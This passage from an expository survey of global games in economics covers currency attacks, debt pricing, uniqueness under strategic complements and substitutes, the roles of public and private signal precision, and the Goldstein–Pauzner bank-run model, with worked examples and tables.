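The two formulas agree only if a(θ*) is one half. In the example above, the original formula gives θ* = 0.52, while the corrected one gives θ* = 0.6, since 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24.

The original formula omits the critical share, and Morris and Shin had concluded that limiting speculators' capital would do little when the state of the economy was plain to see. Heinemann showed that such limits still work. In the example, doubling speculators' money halves the share of them needed to break the peg and raises θ* from 0.6 to about 0.68. Raising the cost of attacking, t, from 0.24 to 0.35 also helps, lowering θ* to 0.5.

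Morris and Shin adopted the correction in a later survey, where they also considered a government that obtains larger currency reserves or a line of credit. When signals are very accurate, the extra funds make a crisis less likely only by changing what speculators expect each other to do. They hardly ever defeat an attack that takes place, because almost all speculators attack below θ* and almost none above it.

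The survey applies the same rule to the price of debt. Many investors have lent money to a project, and each decides whether to extend the loan. An investor who extends it gets 1 if the project succeeds and 0 if it fails, while one who withdraws gets collateral worth κ, between 0 and 1. The project fails if the share of investors who withdraw exceeds θ/z, where z measures how much withdrawals hurt the project. For θ between 0 and z, an investor at the cutoff thinks the project will succeed with probability θ/z and is indifferent when this equals κ. With accurate signals, the project therefore fails when θ is below zκ.

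More collateral protects an investor if the project fails, but it also makes all investors quicker to withdraw. Morris and Shin plot the debt's value before anyone receives a signal, for z = 10 and a standard normal prior. By their formula, debt with no collateral is worth 0.50. Its value drops to about 0.22 with collateral of 0.2 and returns to 0.50 only when collateral reaches 0.5.

### Many players and many actions

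The rule x* = −∫f relies on identical players with two actions. Frankel, Morris and Pauzner (2001), in *Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities*, which appeared as a journal article in 2003, proved uniqueness for any number of players, with different payoffs and any number of actions. In the version that Oyama presents, each player has finitely many actions, ranked from lowest to highest. The state has a continuous density on an interval, and each player observes it with an error that is bounded in size and independent of the state. The payoffs must satisfy four conditions:

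- The game has strategic complements: a player's gain from switching to a higher action does not fall when others choose higher actions.
- There are dominance regions at both ends. In low enough states, each player's lowest action is strictly best whatever the others do, and in high enough states the highest action is.
- Gains rise with the state. For some constant K > 0, an increase of d in the state raises the gain from moving up by one action by at least Kd, whatever the others do.
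- Payoffs are continuous in the state.

The theorem is that, as the errors shrink to zero, all strategies that survive repeated deletion converge to a single profile, except at the finitely many signals where some player's action jumps. In this profile, each player's action never falls as the signal rises. At almost every state, the players end up close to a Nash equilibrium of the game in which that state is known. Unlike in the 1993 theorem, the equilibrium they approach may depend on the distribution of the errors.

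Suppose each player has two actions and the prior is flat. Iteratively deleting dominated strategies, starting from the two dominance regions, leaves only strategies between a bold profile, with the lowest surviving cutoffs, and a cautious profile, with the highest. Both profiles are equilibria, so each player is indifferent at their own cutoff. Sliding one profile towards the other shows that the two must coincide.

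Suppose they did not, and three players had these cutoffs:

| Profile | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Cautious | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Cautious, lowered by 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

Player 2 has the largest gap between the bold and cautious cutoffs, 0.20, and the last row shows every cautious cutoff lowered by that amount. With a signal of 0.50, player 2 is indifferent if the others use the bold cutoffs. If they instead use the lowered cautious cutoffs, they act more often, so under complements player 2's gain from acting is at least zero.

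But player 2's signal is now as far from the others' cutoffs as a signal of 0.70 is in the cautious profile. Under a flat prior, only these distances affect what player 2 expects the others to do, so player 2 expects the same behaviour as at 0.70 in the cautious profile, where the gain is zero. Since the signal is 0.20 lower, the state is probably worse, and the gain must be below zero. The gain can't be both negative and at least zero, so there can be no gap.

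Frankel and colleagues slide the whole graph of each strategy in the same way when there are more than two actions. With other priors, the gap shrinks to zero as the errors do, because the prior matters less.

### What complements contribute to the proof

Before any sliding, the proof requires two extreme profiles that are equilibria in threshold strategies. Their existence follows from strategic complements in three steps. First, a player's best reply to threshold strategies is itself a threshold strategy, as in the investment game.

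The strategies that survive each round of deletion lie in an interval. The best replies to the boldest and the most cautious opponents still possible set the upper and lower limits on how often a player acts, so each round only needs to check these two extremes.

Finally, both ends of the interval are equilibria. The upper limit in each round is the best reply to the upper limit of the round before, so when the process converges, the resulting profile is a best reply to itself. Milgrom and Roberts (1990), in *Rationalizability, Learning, and Equilibrium in Games with Strategic Complementarities*, proved this for a wide class of games of complements, with or without private information. Vives and Van Zandt, in *Monotone Equilibria in Bayesian Games of Strategic Complementarities*, showed that games with private signals have a greatest and a least equilibrium, and that actions rise with the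 signal in both. They assume that a player with a higher signal expects the others' signals to be higher.

These steps produce an interval but do not shrink it to a point. Vives (2007), in *Games of Strategic Complementarities*, gives an example in which people who know their own costs decide whether to adopt a technology. Costs are normally distributed and correlated, and the benefit of adopting equals the share of people who adopt. If costs have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2, Vives's condition guarantees a single equilibrium when the correlation between any two people's costs is above about 0.6. With a lower correlation there are three threshold equilibria, even though the game still has strategic complements. When the correlation is high, a person whose cost equals the cutoff learns little about whether others' costs are above or below it, so the best reply depends less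 on the cutoff others use.

### What fails under substitutes

Part of the argument still holds when actions are substitutes. Dominance regions still rule out some strategies, and players still have the uniform belief, since its proof doesn't depend on the sign of f′. In the large-population entry game with c = 1, the gain from entering is θ − l, so the formula gives a cutoff of 1/2, the same as in the investment game with gain θ − 1 + l. But the argument that leads from this cutoff to a unique equilibrium fails.

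Suppose first that errors are normal with σ = 0.1 and that everyone else enters when their signal is above 1/2. A player who sees 0.55 expects 64% of the others to enter and would lose 0.09 by joining them. A player who sees 0.45 expects 36% to enter and would gain 0.09. Players just above the cutoff want to stay out and those just below want to enter, so the best reply is not a threshold strategy and the cutoff of 1/2 is not an equilibrium. More generally, Morris and Shin note that if the gain from acting falls with participation over some range at the cutoff state, there is some distribution of errors for which no symmetric threshold equilibrium exists.

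Less accurate signals remove this problem but leave another. At σ = 0.4, both games have exactly one symmetric threshold equilibrium, with a cutoff of 1/2. The table shows the signals at which both actions survive as deletion proceeds.

| Times the best reply is applied | Investment game | Entry game |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| 1 | 0.30 to 0.70 | 0.05 to 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.42 to 0.58 | 0.06 to 0.94 |
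| 3 | 0.47 to 0.53 | 0.06 to 0.94 |
| 10 | 0.50 to 0.50 | 0.06 to 0.94 |

In the entry game, a player has the strongest reason to enter when opponents enter least. Each limit is therefore the best reply to the opposite limit from the previous round. A player does best to enter above 0.06 if everyone else enters above 0.94, and vice versa, so deletion can't remove either strategy.

With two players, these cutoffs form an asymmetric equilibrium in which one player enters at most signals and the other rarely enters. In a large population of identical players, they don't form an equilibrium, because everyone would have the same best reply. Symmetric equilibria therefore no longer bound the interval that remains after deletion, so having only one symmetric equilibrium doesn't make the game dominance solvable. The sliding argument also fails, because lowering the others' cutoffs now makes a player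 less willing to act.

*A fixed point characterization of the dominance-solvability of lattice games* (2007) states that under complements, a game is dominance solvable exactly when it has one Nash equilibrium. Under substitutes, dominance solvability instead requires that only one profile return to itself when players apply the best reply twice. The entry game fails this test at σ = 0.4, because the cutoffs 0.06, 0.50 and 0.94 all return to themselves after two best replies.

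Roy and Sabarwal (2012), in *Characterizing Stability Properties in Games with Strategic Substitutes*, showed that a game with substitutes is dominance solvable exactly when every adaptive process by which players adjust over time leads to the same equilibrium. To check this, it is enough to follow repeated best replies from the lowest or the highest strategies. Harrison and Jara-Moroni (2015), in *A dominance solvable global game with strategic substitutes*, noted that nobody had yet proved uniqueness in global games with substitutes by iterated deletion, and gave a condition under which this method works with three players and two actions.

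## How the precision of signals matters under complements and under substitutes, 1999 to 2006

With a flat prior, the investment game, which has strategic complements, has one equilibrium however accurate the private signals are. The entry game, which has strategic substitutes, has a threshold equilibrium when σ is 0.4 but not when it is 0.1. The flat prior leaves out the information that players usually share, such as a forecast, a credit rating or a market price.

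### Shared information under complements

In their survey of global games, Morris and Shin add public information to the investment game. Everyone knows that θ comes from a normal distribution with mean y and standard deviation τ, so y acts as a public signal. Each player also sees a private signal with standard deviation σ, as before. Precision is one divided by the variance, so public information has precision α = 1/τ² and private signals have precision β = 1/σ².

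A player who sees x weights the two sources by their precision and expects θ to be

m(x) = (αy + βx)/(α + β).

The player's belief about another player's signal has the same mean as the player's belief about θ. Its variance is 1/(α + β) + 1/β, the variance of the player's belief about θ plus the variance of the other player's error.

Suppose every player invests when their signal is above a cutoff k. Under a flat prior, a player whose signal is exactly k expects half of the others to invest. With public information y, this player expects most of the others to stay out if k is above y, because the public information is evidence that θ is below k and that most of the others have lower signals. If k is below y, the player expects most of them to invest. Since players are less willing to invest when they expect others to stay out, a high cutoff can be self-fulfilling, and so can a low one.

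Let κ be the estimate of θ at which players are indifferent. Morris and Shin show that it solves

κ = Φ(√γ(κ − y)), where γ = α²(α + β)/(β(α + 2β)).

The standard normal density never exceeds 1/√(2π), so the right-hand side rises with κ at a rate of at most √γ/√(2π). If γ is at most 2π, there is one solution and the game is dominance solvable. If γ is larger, there are several solutions for some values of y.

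For example, let σ and τ both be 0.1 and let y = 0.5. Then γ is about 67 and there are three threshold equilibria. In each one, players invest when their estimate of θ is above a cutoff, which is 0.5 in one equilibrium, very close to 0 in another and very close to 1 in the third. The equilibria with cutoffs near 0 and 1 are almost the extreme equilibria of the game in which θ is common knowledge. If τ rises to 0.2, γ falls to 3.5 and only the equilibrium with a cutoff of 0.5 remains. Several equilibria return if public information becomes precise enough while the precision of private signals stays fixed. Making private signals precise enough, with the precision of public information fixed, then leaves only one.

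Public news has an unusually strong effect even where the equilibrium is unique. When σ = 0.1, τ = 0.2 and y = 0.5, a player with a private signal of 0.5 is indifferent. If y rises by 0.01, a player whose private signal is 0.0025 lower has the same estimate of θ as before. But the private signal at which players are indifferent falls by about 0.039, roughly fifteen times as much, because each player knows that the others have seen the better news too. Morris and Shin call this the publicity multiplier. They connect it with Michael Chwe's study of Super Bowl advertising, which found that the companies paying a premium for large audiences sold products that people prefer to buy when others do.

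The condition is simpler in a game of regime change, a stylised version of the currency attack. Attacking costs t, between 0 and 1, and brings in 1 if the share of attackers exceeds θ. Morris and Shin (2005), in *Endogenous Public Signals and Coordination*, trace the result for this kind of game to their own 1999 working paper on the price of debt. The equilibrium is unique for every y exactly when

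α² ≤ 2πβ.

To derive this, let θ* be the highest state at which the attack succeeds. Combining the attackers' indifference with the requirement that exactly a share θ* attack at θ* gives

Φ⁻¹(θ*) − (α/√β)θ* = a constant that depends on y, t and the two precisions.

The slope of Φ⁻¹ is never below √(2π), so the left-hand side always rises if α/√β is at most √(2π). If the ratio is larger, that side falls over some range, and the equation can have three solutions. In terms of standard deviations, uniqueness requires τ² to be at least σ/√(2π). With σ = 0.1, τ must be at least 0.20, while with σ = 0.025, a τ of 0.10 is enough.

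### A market price as the public signal

Comparisons of this kind change one precision and hold the other fixed. In *Crises and Prices* (2006), Angeletos and Werning argued that this is unrealistic in a crisis, when people watch prices closely for signs of what others know. In 2001, before Argentina's devaluation and default, the press reported the steady fall in bank deposits and the worsening forward rate for the peso, and people making large decisions followed both. Andrew Atkeson had already pointed out that a price which fully revealed θ would restore common knowledge. Angeletos and Werning studied what happens when the price reveals θ only imperfectly.

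Their players first trade an asset that pays θ, and then play the game of regime change. The supply of the asset is random, with standard deviation ω, and nobody observes it. All traders are equally averse to risk, with a coefficient r that does not depend on their wealth. A trader with signal x who sees the price p buys

β(x − p)/r

units. More accurate signals make traders bet more heavily on them. Averaged over everyone, demand is β(θ − p)/r. Setting this equal to the random supply shows that the price equals θ plus noise with standard deviation

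σₚ = rωσ².

Halving the errors in private signals therefore cuts the noise in the price to a quarter. The equilibrium stays unique only if public noise falls no faster than the square root of σ. Replacing τ with σₚ in the earlier condition shows that there are several equilibria when r²ω²σ³ is below 1/√(2π). The following figures assume rω = 10.

| Private error σ | Noise in the price | Least public noise that allows uniqueness | Equilibria |
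|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 1.60 | 0.40 | One |
| 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.28 | One |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | Several |
| 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.14 | Several |

In this model, more accurate private signals lead to several equilibria instead of one. As σ goes to zero, there is an equilibrium in which the attack succeeds at every θ between 0 and 1, and another in which it fails at all of them.

Angeletos and Werning find a similar pattern when players see a noisy public signal of how many are attacking, and when the asset pays less after a larger attack. In the second case, the price itself can take several values, because a higher price discourages attackers, which raises the asset's payoff, and so demand can rise with the price. Even when the equilibrium is unique, less private noise can make the attack's outcome more sensitive to random shocks to the asset's supply.

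The reversal depends on how information gets into the price. If the asset pays θ plus a further random amount, the price stays noisy however precise the private signals are. The equilibrium is then unique again when private signals are precise enough, though making them more precise can still create several equilibria before that point.

In their 2005 reply, Morris and Shin questioned whether public signals usually reveal so much. They gave each player two private signals, each with an error of its own and an error shared by all signals of the same kind. Announcing the average estimate of θ then does not make θ common knowledge, because the average combines the two shared errors in the wrong proportions. In Angeletos and Werning's market, the price does weight the two kinds of signal correctly as the noise in supply vanishes, contrary to what Morris and Shin had expected of prices. They attributed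 this to a special feature of that market. In the limit, everyone knows that there are no gains from trade, yet anyone with unrevealed information would still want to trade on it, so no such information can remain. They doubted that the result would hold where people have other reasons to trade.

### Guesnerie's question about substitutes

None of this work dealt with substitutes. At a conference on coordination failures in June 2004, Roger Guesnerie asked whether incomplete information also helps under substitutes. *Strategic Substitutabilities versus Strategic Complementarities* (Guesnerie 2005) is the published version. Guesnerie calls an equilibrium eductively stable if players can reach it by reasoning alone, given that the model and everyone's rationality are common knowledge. In the games considered here, eductive stability is the same as dominance solvability.

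In the leading example, farmers decide whether to plant a crop before they know its price, and a larger harvest lowers the price. Suppose that the price is 1 − Q when a share Q of farmers plant, and that each farmer plants if the expected price covers their cost. If costs are spread evenly between 0 and 2, an expected price of P leads a share P/2 to plant. The price can't exceed 1, so at most half of the farmers plant. The price is then at least 0.5, so at least a quarter plant, which keeps the price at or below 0.75. Repeating this reasoning narrows the range to the equilibrium, in which a third of the farmers plant.

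If costs are instead spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, there is still one equilibrium, in which two thirds of farmers plant, but reasoning no longer leads to it. If farmers expect nobody to plant, they expect a price of 1, so all of them plant. If they expect everyone to plant, they expect a price of 0, so none do. Each extreme is the best reply to the other, and Guesnerie calls such a pair a cycle of order 2, or two-cycle. He shows that players can rule out only the outcomes that lie outside the outermost two-cycle. Near the equilibrium, the reasoning converges only if supply responds less to the price than demand does.

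Guesnerie believed that substitutes were more important in macroeconomics than the literature on coordination failures suggested. When firms expect others to produce more, they expect higher incomes and more demand, which makes their output decisions complements. But more output also lowers prices if prices are free to move, which makes the decisions substitutes, and in Guesnerie's model this effect is stronger. The income effect still helps players coordinate, so they can do it even when supply responds more strongly to prices than demand does, up to a ratio equal to the Keynesian multiplier, which is 2 if people spend half of any extra income.

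To add incomplete information, Guesnerie supposed that each farmer knows only their own cost and that costs are closely bunched around an unknown average. Under complements, this bunching favours contagion. Under substitutes, the reasoning soon stops. If farmers with very high costs drop out, a farmer with an ordinary cost infers that hardly anyone has such a high cost, expects the harvest to be almost as large as before, and has little new reason to plant. Guesnerie concluded that incomplete information tends to make coordination harder under substitutes, but did not present the argument as a proof.

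### Morris and Shin's conditions

Stephen Morris found the argument intriguing, and in January 2005 he and Shin wrote short notes working it out for one family of games. In a large population, player i gets xᵢ from action 1 and cl from action 0, where l is the share of players who choose action 0. As that share rises, action 0 becomes more attractive if c is positive, so actions are complements, and less attractive if c is negative, so actions are substitutes. The xᵢ have mean θ and precision β in the population, and θ has mean y and precision α. Each player's xᵢ therefore also gives information about other players' payoffs from action 1.

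Write w = β/(α + β) for the weight that a player puts on their own signal when estimating θ, and let

q = √(β(α + β)/(α + 2β)),

the square root of the precision of a player's belief about another player's signal. If the others choose action 1 above a cutoff k, the gain from action 1 for a player who sees x is

u(x, k) = x − cΦ(q(k − m(x))).

Under complements, this gain rises with x, so a threshold equilibrium exists wherever u(k, k) = 0. At x = k, the distance k − m(k) equals (1 − w)(k − y), so u(k, k) rises with k at a rate of at least 1 − cq(1 − w)/√(2π). There is one solution for every y if and only if cq(1 − w) ≤ √(2π), which works out as

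c ≤ √(2π(α + β)(α + 2β)/(α²β)).

Because actions are complements, the same condition makes the game dominance solvable.

Under substitutes, u(k, k) always rises with k, so there is never more than one candidate for the cutoff. But the candidate may fail, because a player with a higher signal expects others to have higher signals too, which means less crowding at action 0. The gain rises with x at a rate of at least 1 − |c|qw/√(2π). If this is negative, the gain actually falls at the candidate cutoff when y = c/2, as it did in the entry game with σ = 0.1. A threshold equilibrium therefore exists for every y if and only if

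c ≥ −√(2π(α + β)(α + 2β)/β³).

Dominance solvability requires more. Under substitutes, as in the entry game, iterated deletion of dominated strategies ends at two cutoffs, each the best reply to the other. The game is dominance solvable only if these cutoffs are equal. Suppose they are a distance D apart. We can compare a player at the high cutoff, whose opponents use the low one, with a player at the low cutoff, whose opponents use the high one.

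For the second player, the others' cutoff is higher by D and the estimate of the others' signals is lower by wD. Both differences make the second player expect more people to choose action 0. The expected share is higher, but by less than q(1 + w)D/√(2π). Both players are indifferent, so the difference in what action 0 pays them must equal D, the difference in their own signals. This is impossible if |c|q(1 + w) ≤ √(2π). If |c| is any larger, setting y = c/2 produces a two-cycle with cutoffs on either side of c/2. The condition is therefore

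c ≥ −√(2π(α + β)/(β(α + 2β))).

(Proposition 10 of the notes prints a different bound, but its proof leads to this one.) Putting the two sides together, the game is dominance solvable for every y if and only if

−√(2π(α + β)/(β(α + 2β))) ≤ c ≤ √(2π(α + β)(α + 2β)/(α²β)).

With β fixed at 100, the upper limit on c grows without bound as α approaches zero, so the game is dominance solvable for any positive c once α is small enough. Under substitutes, where c is negative, the game with α close to zero is dominance solvable only down to c = −0.18, but a threshold equilibrium exists down to −0.35. The second limit is 2 + α/β times the first, so the range of negative c with a threshold equilibrium is always at least twice as wide as the range where the game is dominance solvable.

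### Two roads

A choice between two roads shows what happens between the two limits. Action 0 is a main road that is |c| hours slower when everyone uses it than when it is empty. Action 1 is a side road that delays driver i by −xᵢ hours. The side-road delays vary between drivers with a standard deviation of 0.1 hours (6 minutes) around an average that nobody knows. The two limits on |c| are then 10.6 and 21.3 minutes.

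Suppose full crowding delays a driver by 9 minutes. A driver will take the side road if it causes no delay, and will not if it causes a delay of more than 9 minutes. Further rounds of deletion narrow the range of possible cutoffs to between 1.8 and 7.2 minutes, then 2.7 and 6.3, and eventually to 4.5. All drivers can work out that they should take the side road when it delays them by less than 4.5 minutes.

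If full crowding adds 15 minutes, a threshold equilibrium with a cutoff of 7.5 minutes still exists, but deleting dominated strategies rules out only cutoffs below 0.9 minutes or above 14.1. A driver who thinks the others accept side-road delays of up to 14.1 minutes expects the main road to be nearly empty, and so accepts a delay of at most 0.9 minutes. If the driver instead thinks the others accept at most 0.9 minutes, he or she expects a jam on the main road and accepts up to 14.1.

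At 30 minutes, the threshold equilibrium disappears as well. The only candidate is a cutoff of 15 minutes, but a driver who would lose 17 minutes on the side road expects to lose 17.8 on the main road, and so prefers the side road.

In *Expectational coordination in simple economic contexts*, Guesnerie and Jara-Moroni (2009) later compared several criteria for successful coordination. When two-cycles exist, the criteria allow different sets of outcomes, but all the sets depend on the two-cycles.

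### Why precision works in opposite directions

The next table fixes public precision at α = 10, which means a τ of about 0.32, and makes private signals more accurate.

| Private error σ | Complements: dominance solvable up to c = | Substitutes: dominance solvable down to c = | Substitutes: threshold equilibrium down to c = |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 2.3 | −0.38 | −0.92 |
| 0.10 | 3.8 | −0.18 | −0.38 |
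| 0.05 | 7.2 | −0.09 | −0.18 |

More precise private signals widen the range in which equilibrium is unique under complements and narrow it under substitutes. For complements, this holds only when the precision of private signals, β, is above about 0.7 times the precision of public information, α, so the exception arises only when private signals are less precise than public information.

Under complements, uniqueness depends on how a player at the common cutoff ranks their own signal among the others. Accurate private signals make the public news almost irrelevant to that ranking, so the player expects about half of the others to have higher signals, wherever the cutoff is. Under substitutes, uniqueness depends on the beliefs of players at two different cutoffs. Accurate signals make each of them more certain which side of the other cutoff most people are on, and this certainty sustains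 the two-cycle. As the noise σ goes to zero, even slight crowding rules out both dominance solvability and the threshold equilibrium. Vanishing noise, which gives the sharpest predictions under complements, is therefore the worst case under substitutes when players are identical. However, Harrison proved in *Global Games with Strategic Substitutes* that it selects one equilibrium when players' payoffs differ in commonly known ways.

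Public information also has opposite effects in the two cases. If α rises while β stays fixed, the range of c shrinks for complements, and both ranges grow for substitutes. When θ is practically known, a player learns almost nothing about the others from their own signal, so the gain from action 1 rises with the signal and a threshold equilibrium exists however strong the crowding is. The notes attach this limit to the wrong case. The condition for dominance solvability becomes |c| ≤ √(2π)σ, or about 2.5σ, for both complements and substitutes.

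Uniqueness then comes from real differences between players, who all know how payoffs vary in the population. Morris and Shin call this global heterogeneity in their survey. Local heterogeneity means that each player faces others whose payoffs differ slightly from their own, as when α is close to zero. Under complements, a tiny amount of local heterogeneity is enough for uniqueness at any c. Under substitutes, local heterogeneity gives uniqueness only for |c| up to about 1.8σ, a lower limit than with global heterogeneity.

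This does not require uncertainty about θ. In one of the survey's examples, people live along a line, invest more readily the further right they live, and care about what their neighbours do. Everyone's location is known, yet the solution is the same as in the investment game, with a cutoff at 1/2. Morris and Shin's *Heterogeneity and Uniqueness in Interaction Games* uses this equivalence to treat games with private signals, games between neighbours and games between randomly matched players together, under complements. The 2005 notes extend one of that paper's games, where c was 1, to negative values of c.

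Players can also differ in what they believe before any signals arrive. Kuhle (2013), in *A Global Game with Heterogenous Priors*, studies the game of regime change when players openly disagree about the mean of θ. If the means they believe in have a standard deviation of d across the population, there is one threshold equilibrium for all parameter values if and only if

√(β/α² + d²) ≥ 1/√(2π).

Without disagreement, this is the usual condition α² ≤ 2πβ. If d is above 0.4, there is only one threshold equilibrium however precise the other information is, because too few people hold beliefs moderate enough to go along with either outcome.

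### When everyone values the state itself

In the investment and entry games, a player's payoff depends on θ and not on the signal. Changing the notes' game in this way replaces x with m(x) in the gain from action 1:

u(x, k) = m(x) − cΦ(q(k − m(x))).

A one-unit rise in the signal now raises the payoff from action 1 by only w, while its effect on beliefs about others stays the same. Both limits therefore shrink by the factor w, and the game is dominance solvable for every y if and only if

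−√(2πβ/((α + β)(α + 2β))) ≤ c ≤ √(2πβ(α + 2β)/(α²(α + β))).

Setting c = 1 on the right-hand side gives the condition γ ≤ 2π for the investment game. With almost no public information, w is close to 1 and the limits are the same as before. More accurate private signals again widen the range for complements and, once β is above about 0.7α, narrow it for substitutes.

Public information has a different effect under substitutes in this version. Making it more precise narrows the range of c for which the game is dominance solvable on both sides of zero, and as α grows without bound, the game is not dominance solvable for any c other than zero. The players have no personal differences in payoffs, so the game approaches the one in which θ is common knowledge.

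For the entry game with a crowding loss of 1, the condition on the left applies with c = −1. Under a flat prior, a threshold equilibrium exists when σ is at least 0.28, but the game is dominance solvable only when σ is at least 0.56. If the players also share public news as accurate as their private signals, dominance solvability requires σ to be at least 0.98.

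## Bank runs, where the incentive to join peaks early, 2000 to 2005

Depositors join a bank run because they expect others to withdraw, but withdrawals are strategic complements only until the bank runs out of money. After that, each extra withdrawer lowers the others' chance of being paid, so the incentive to join is strongest when withdrawals just exhaust the bank's money and weaker when everyone withdraws. Goldstein and Pauzner (2005) proved in *Demand–Deposit Contracts and the Probability of Bank Runs* that private signals can still leave a single equilibrium.

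### A bank that can run out of money

They start from the model that Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig published in 1983. Each member of a large population deposits one unit of money, which the bank invests. Each unit yields 1 if the bank liquidates it early, or, if left to mature, R with probability p(θ) and nothing otherwise. The state θ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and p rises with θ.

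A share λ of depositors turn out to be impatient, meaning they need their money early and always withdraw. The others are patient and can wait. The bank can't tell the two groups apart, so it promises r₁ to anyone who withdraws early. It pays people in order of arrival until the money runs out, and those who waited share whatever is left at the end.

If r₁ is above 1, the bank insures depositors against turning out to be impatient, but it cannot pay everyone at once. It goes bankrupt when the share of depositors who withdraw, n, reaches 1/r₁. If θ is common knowledge and the investment is good enough, there is one equilibrium in which only impatient depositors withdraw and another in which everyone does.

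Let u be the utility of money, with u(0) = 0. As long as the bank survives the early withdrawals (n ≤ 1/r₁), a patient depositor's gain from waiting is

v(θ, n) = p(θ)u(R(1 − nr₁)/(1 − n)) − u(r₁).

The bank has 1 − nr₁ units left to mature, and the 1 − n people who waited share the proceeds. If n is above 1/r₁, waiting pays nothing, while a person in the queue receives r₁ with probability 1/(nr₁). The gain from waiting is then

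v(θ, n) = −u(r₁)/(nr₁).

For example, let λ = 0.2, r₁ = 1.25, R = 4 and p(θ) = θ, and suppose depositors care only about the average amount they receive. (Goldstein and Pauzner assume risk aversion, which gives the bank a reason to promise more than 1, but their uniqueness proof does not need it.) The bank goes bankrupt when 80% withdraw. At θ = 0.6, a patient depositor faces these average payments:

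| Share who withdraw | Payment from withdrawing | Payment from waiting | Gain from waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 | 2.25 | 1.00 |
| 40% | 1.25 | 2.00 | 0.75 |
| 60% | 1.25 | 1.50 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 1.25 | 1.00 | −0.25 |
| 80% | 1.25 | 0 | −1.25 |
| 90% | 1.11 | 0 | −1.11 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0 | −1.00 |

The depositors' actions are complements until 80% of them withdraw, and substitutes beyond that. Goldstein and Pauzner call this one-sided strategic complementarity, which means that more withdrawals reduce the gain from waiting whenever that gain is positive. It implies a weaker property called single crossing, which means that as more depositors wait, the gain from waiting changes sign only once, from negative to positive. In the example, the sign changes when about 66% withdraw.

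The proof also needs dominance regions. In the example, if θ is below 1/3, a patient depositor should withdraw regardless of what the others do. Diamond and Dybvig's model has no upper dominance region, because a complete run bankrupts even an excellent bank. Goldstein and Pauzner add one by assuming that, when θ is very close to 1, investments yield R even if the bank liquidates them early. Alternatively, an outside investor who is sure that the bank's returns would be very high might buy it. Without an upper dominance region, a run at every signal is also an equilibrium.

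### The only possible cutoff

Each depositor observes θ with an error uniformly distributed between −ε and ε. Suppose all patient depositors withdraw when their signals are below a cutoff k. A depositor whose signal is exactly k considers every share of withdrawals between λ and 1 equally likely, by the same reasoning as in the currency-attack model.

Raising k does not change this belief, but it makes waiting more rewarding because the state is probably better. The gain from waiting at the cutoff therefore equals zero at exactly one value, θ*. When ε is very small, θ* solves

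p(θ*) = u(r₁)(1 − λr₁ + ln r₁) / (r₁ ∫ u(R(1 − nr₁)/(1 − n)) dn),

where the integral runs from n = λ to n = 1/r₁. In the example, θ* is about 0.603. This step requires neither single crossing nor uniform errors, because the belief at the cutoff is the same for any continuous error distribution under a flat prior.

It remains to show that depositors with signals below θ* want to withdraw and those with signals above it want to wait. This would follow immediately if withdrawals were strategic complements throughout. But a depositor with a lower signal expects more withdrawals, and if the bank is already bankrupt, more withdrawals may weaken the incentive to withdraw.

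Goldstein and Pauzner solve this problem with single crossing and uniform errors. If everyone uses the cutoff θ*, the gain from waiting changes sign once, from negative in low states to positive in high ones. A depositor with signal x averages this gain over all states from x − ε to x + ε with equal weight. At x = θ*, the average is zero. For a lower signal, the range drops some states at the top, where the gain is positive on balance, and adds states at the bottom, where everyone withdraws and waiting loses money, so the average is negative.

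In the example with a tiny ε, a depositor whose signal is ε below the cutoff thinks there is a one-half chance that everyone withdraws, and would lose 0.86 by waiting. One whose signal is ε above the cutoff would gain 0.87 by waiting.

### Ruling out equilibria of other shapes

So far, the argument shows only that there is one threshold equilibrium. Suppose there were another equilibrium in which some depositors wait even though others with higher signals withdraw. Let B be the highest signal at which waiting is not strictly better than withdrawing, so that everyone above B waits. Let A be the next signal below B at which withdrawing is not strictly better than waiting, so that everyone between A and B withdraws. Depositors below A may either withdraw or wait.

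Depositors at A and B must both be indifferent. Goldstein and Pauzner show that this is impossible, because waiting is worth more at B.

Both depositors consider a range of states of width 2ε. Any states in both ranges contribute equally to both averages, so the averages can differ only because of the upper part of B's range and the lower part of A's. At the top of B's range, only impatient depositors withdraw. As the state falls from there, the share who withdraw rises as fast as possible, because signals shift from above B, where patient depositors wait, to between A and B, where they withdraw.

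Goldstein and Pauzner then match the highest state in B's part with the lowest state in A's part, the second highest with the second lowest, and so on. In every pair, A's state is worse and at least as many people withdraw in it. Under full complements, this would complete the proof. But if 80% withdraw in B's state and 100% in A's, a depositor who waits loses 1.25 in B's state and only 1.00 in A's, while the proof needs the loss in A's state to be at least as large.

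They therefore treat gains and losses separately. By one-sided complementarity, more withdrawals reduce the gain from waiting in states where waiting is profitable, and the total gains are smaller at A. For losses, they compare the two depositors at the same share of withdrawals instead of in matched states. Since the share changes as fast as possible in B's part, each loss-making share covers at least as many states in A's part as in B's, and the states in A's part are worse. The total losses are therefore at least as large at A, so the depositors at A and B can't both be indifferent.

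This last part of the proof needs one-sided complementarity, not just single crossing. It also relies on uniform errors, which give every state in a depositor's range the same weight and cap how fast the share can change.

### A unique equilibrium that deletion does not reach

This proof works with equilibria rather than iterated deletion. Goldstein and Pauzner mention that, if ε is small enough, deletion can show that patient depositors must withdraw below θ*. But it does not necessarily show that they must wait above θ*.

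Suppose a depositor in the example has a signal of 0.61 and ε is tiny. If everyone with a lower signal withdraws and everyone with a higher signal waits, this depositor gains 0.014 by waiting. But a partial run can give a stronger reason to withdraw than a complete one. Suppose the others withdraw only if their signals are between 0.61 − 1.5ε and 0.61. Then, in the lowest quarter of the states the depositor considers possible, exactly 80% of the population withdraw, which is just enough to bankrupt the bank while everyone in the queue still gets paid in full. Waiting now loses 0.02.

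For signals between 0.603 and about 0.619, both actions survive every round of deletion, because each is the best response to some combination of actions by other players with signals in that range. The game is therefore not dominance solvable, even though it has only one equilibrium.

### Errors that are not uniform

With other error distributions, even the threshold equilibrium can disappear. This can happen when each depositor's error has a three-quarters chance of being drawn uniformly from some range. Otherwise, the depositor overestimates θ by a larger amount, which is almost the same for everyone who makes this mistake. Depositors don't know which kind of error they have made, and all the errors can be as small as we like.

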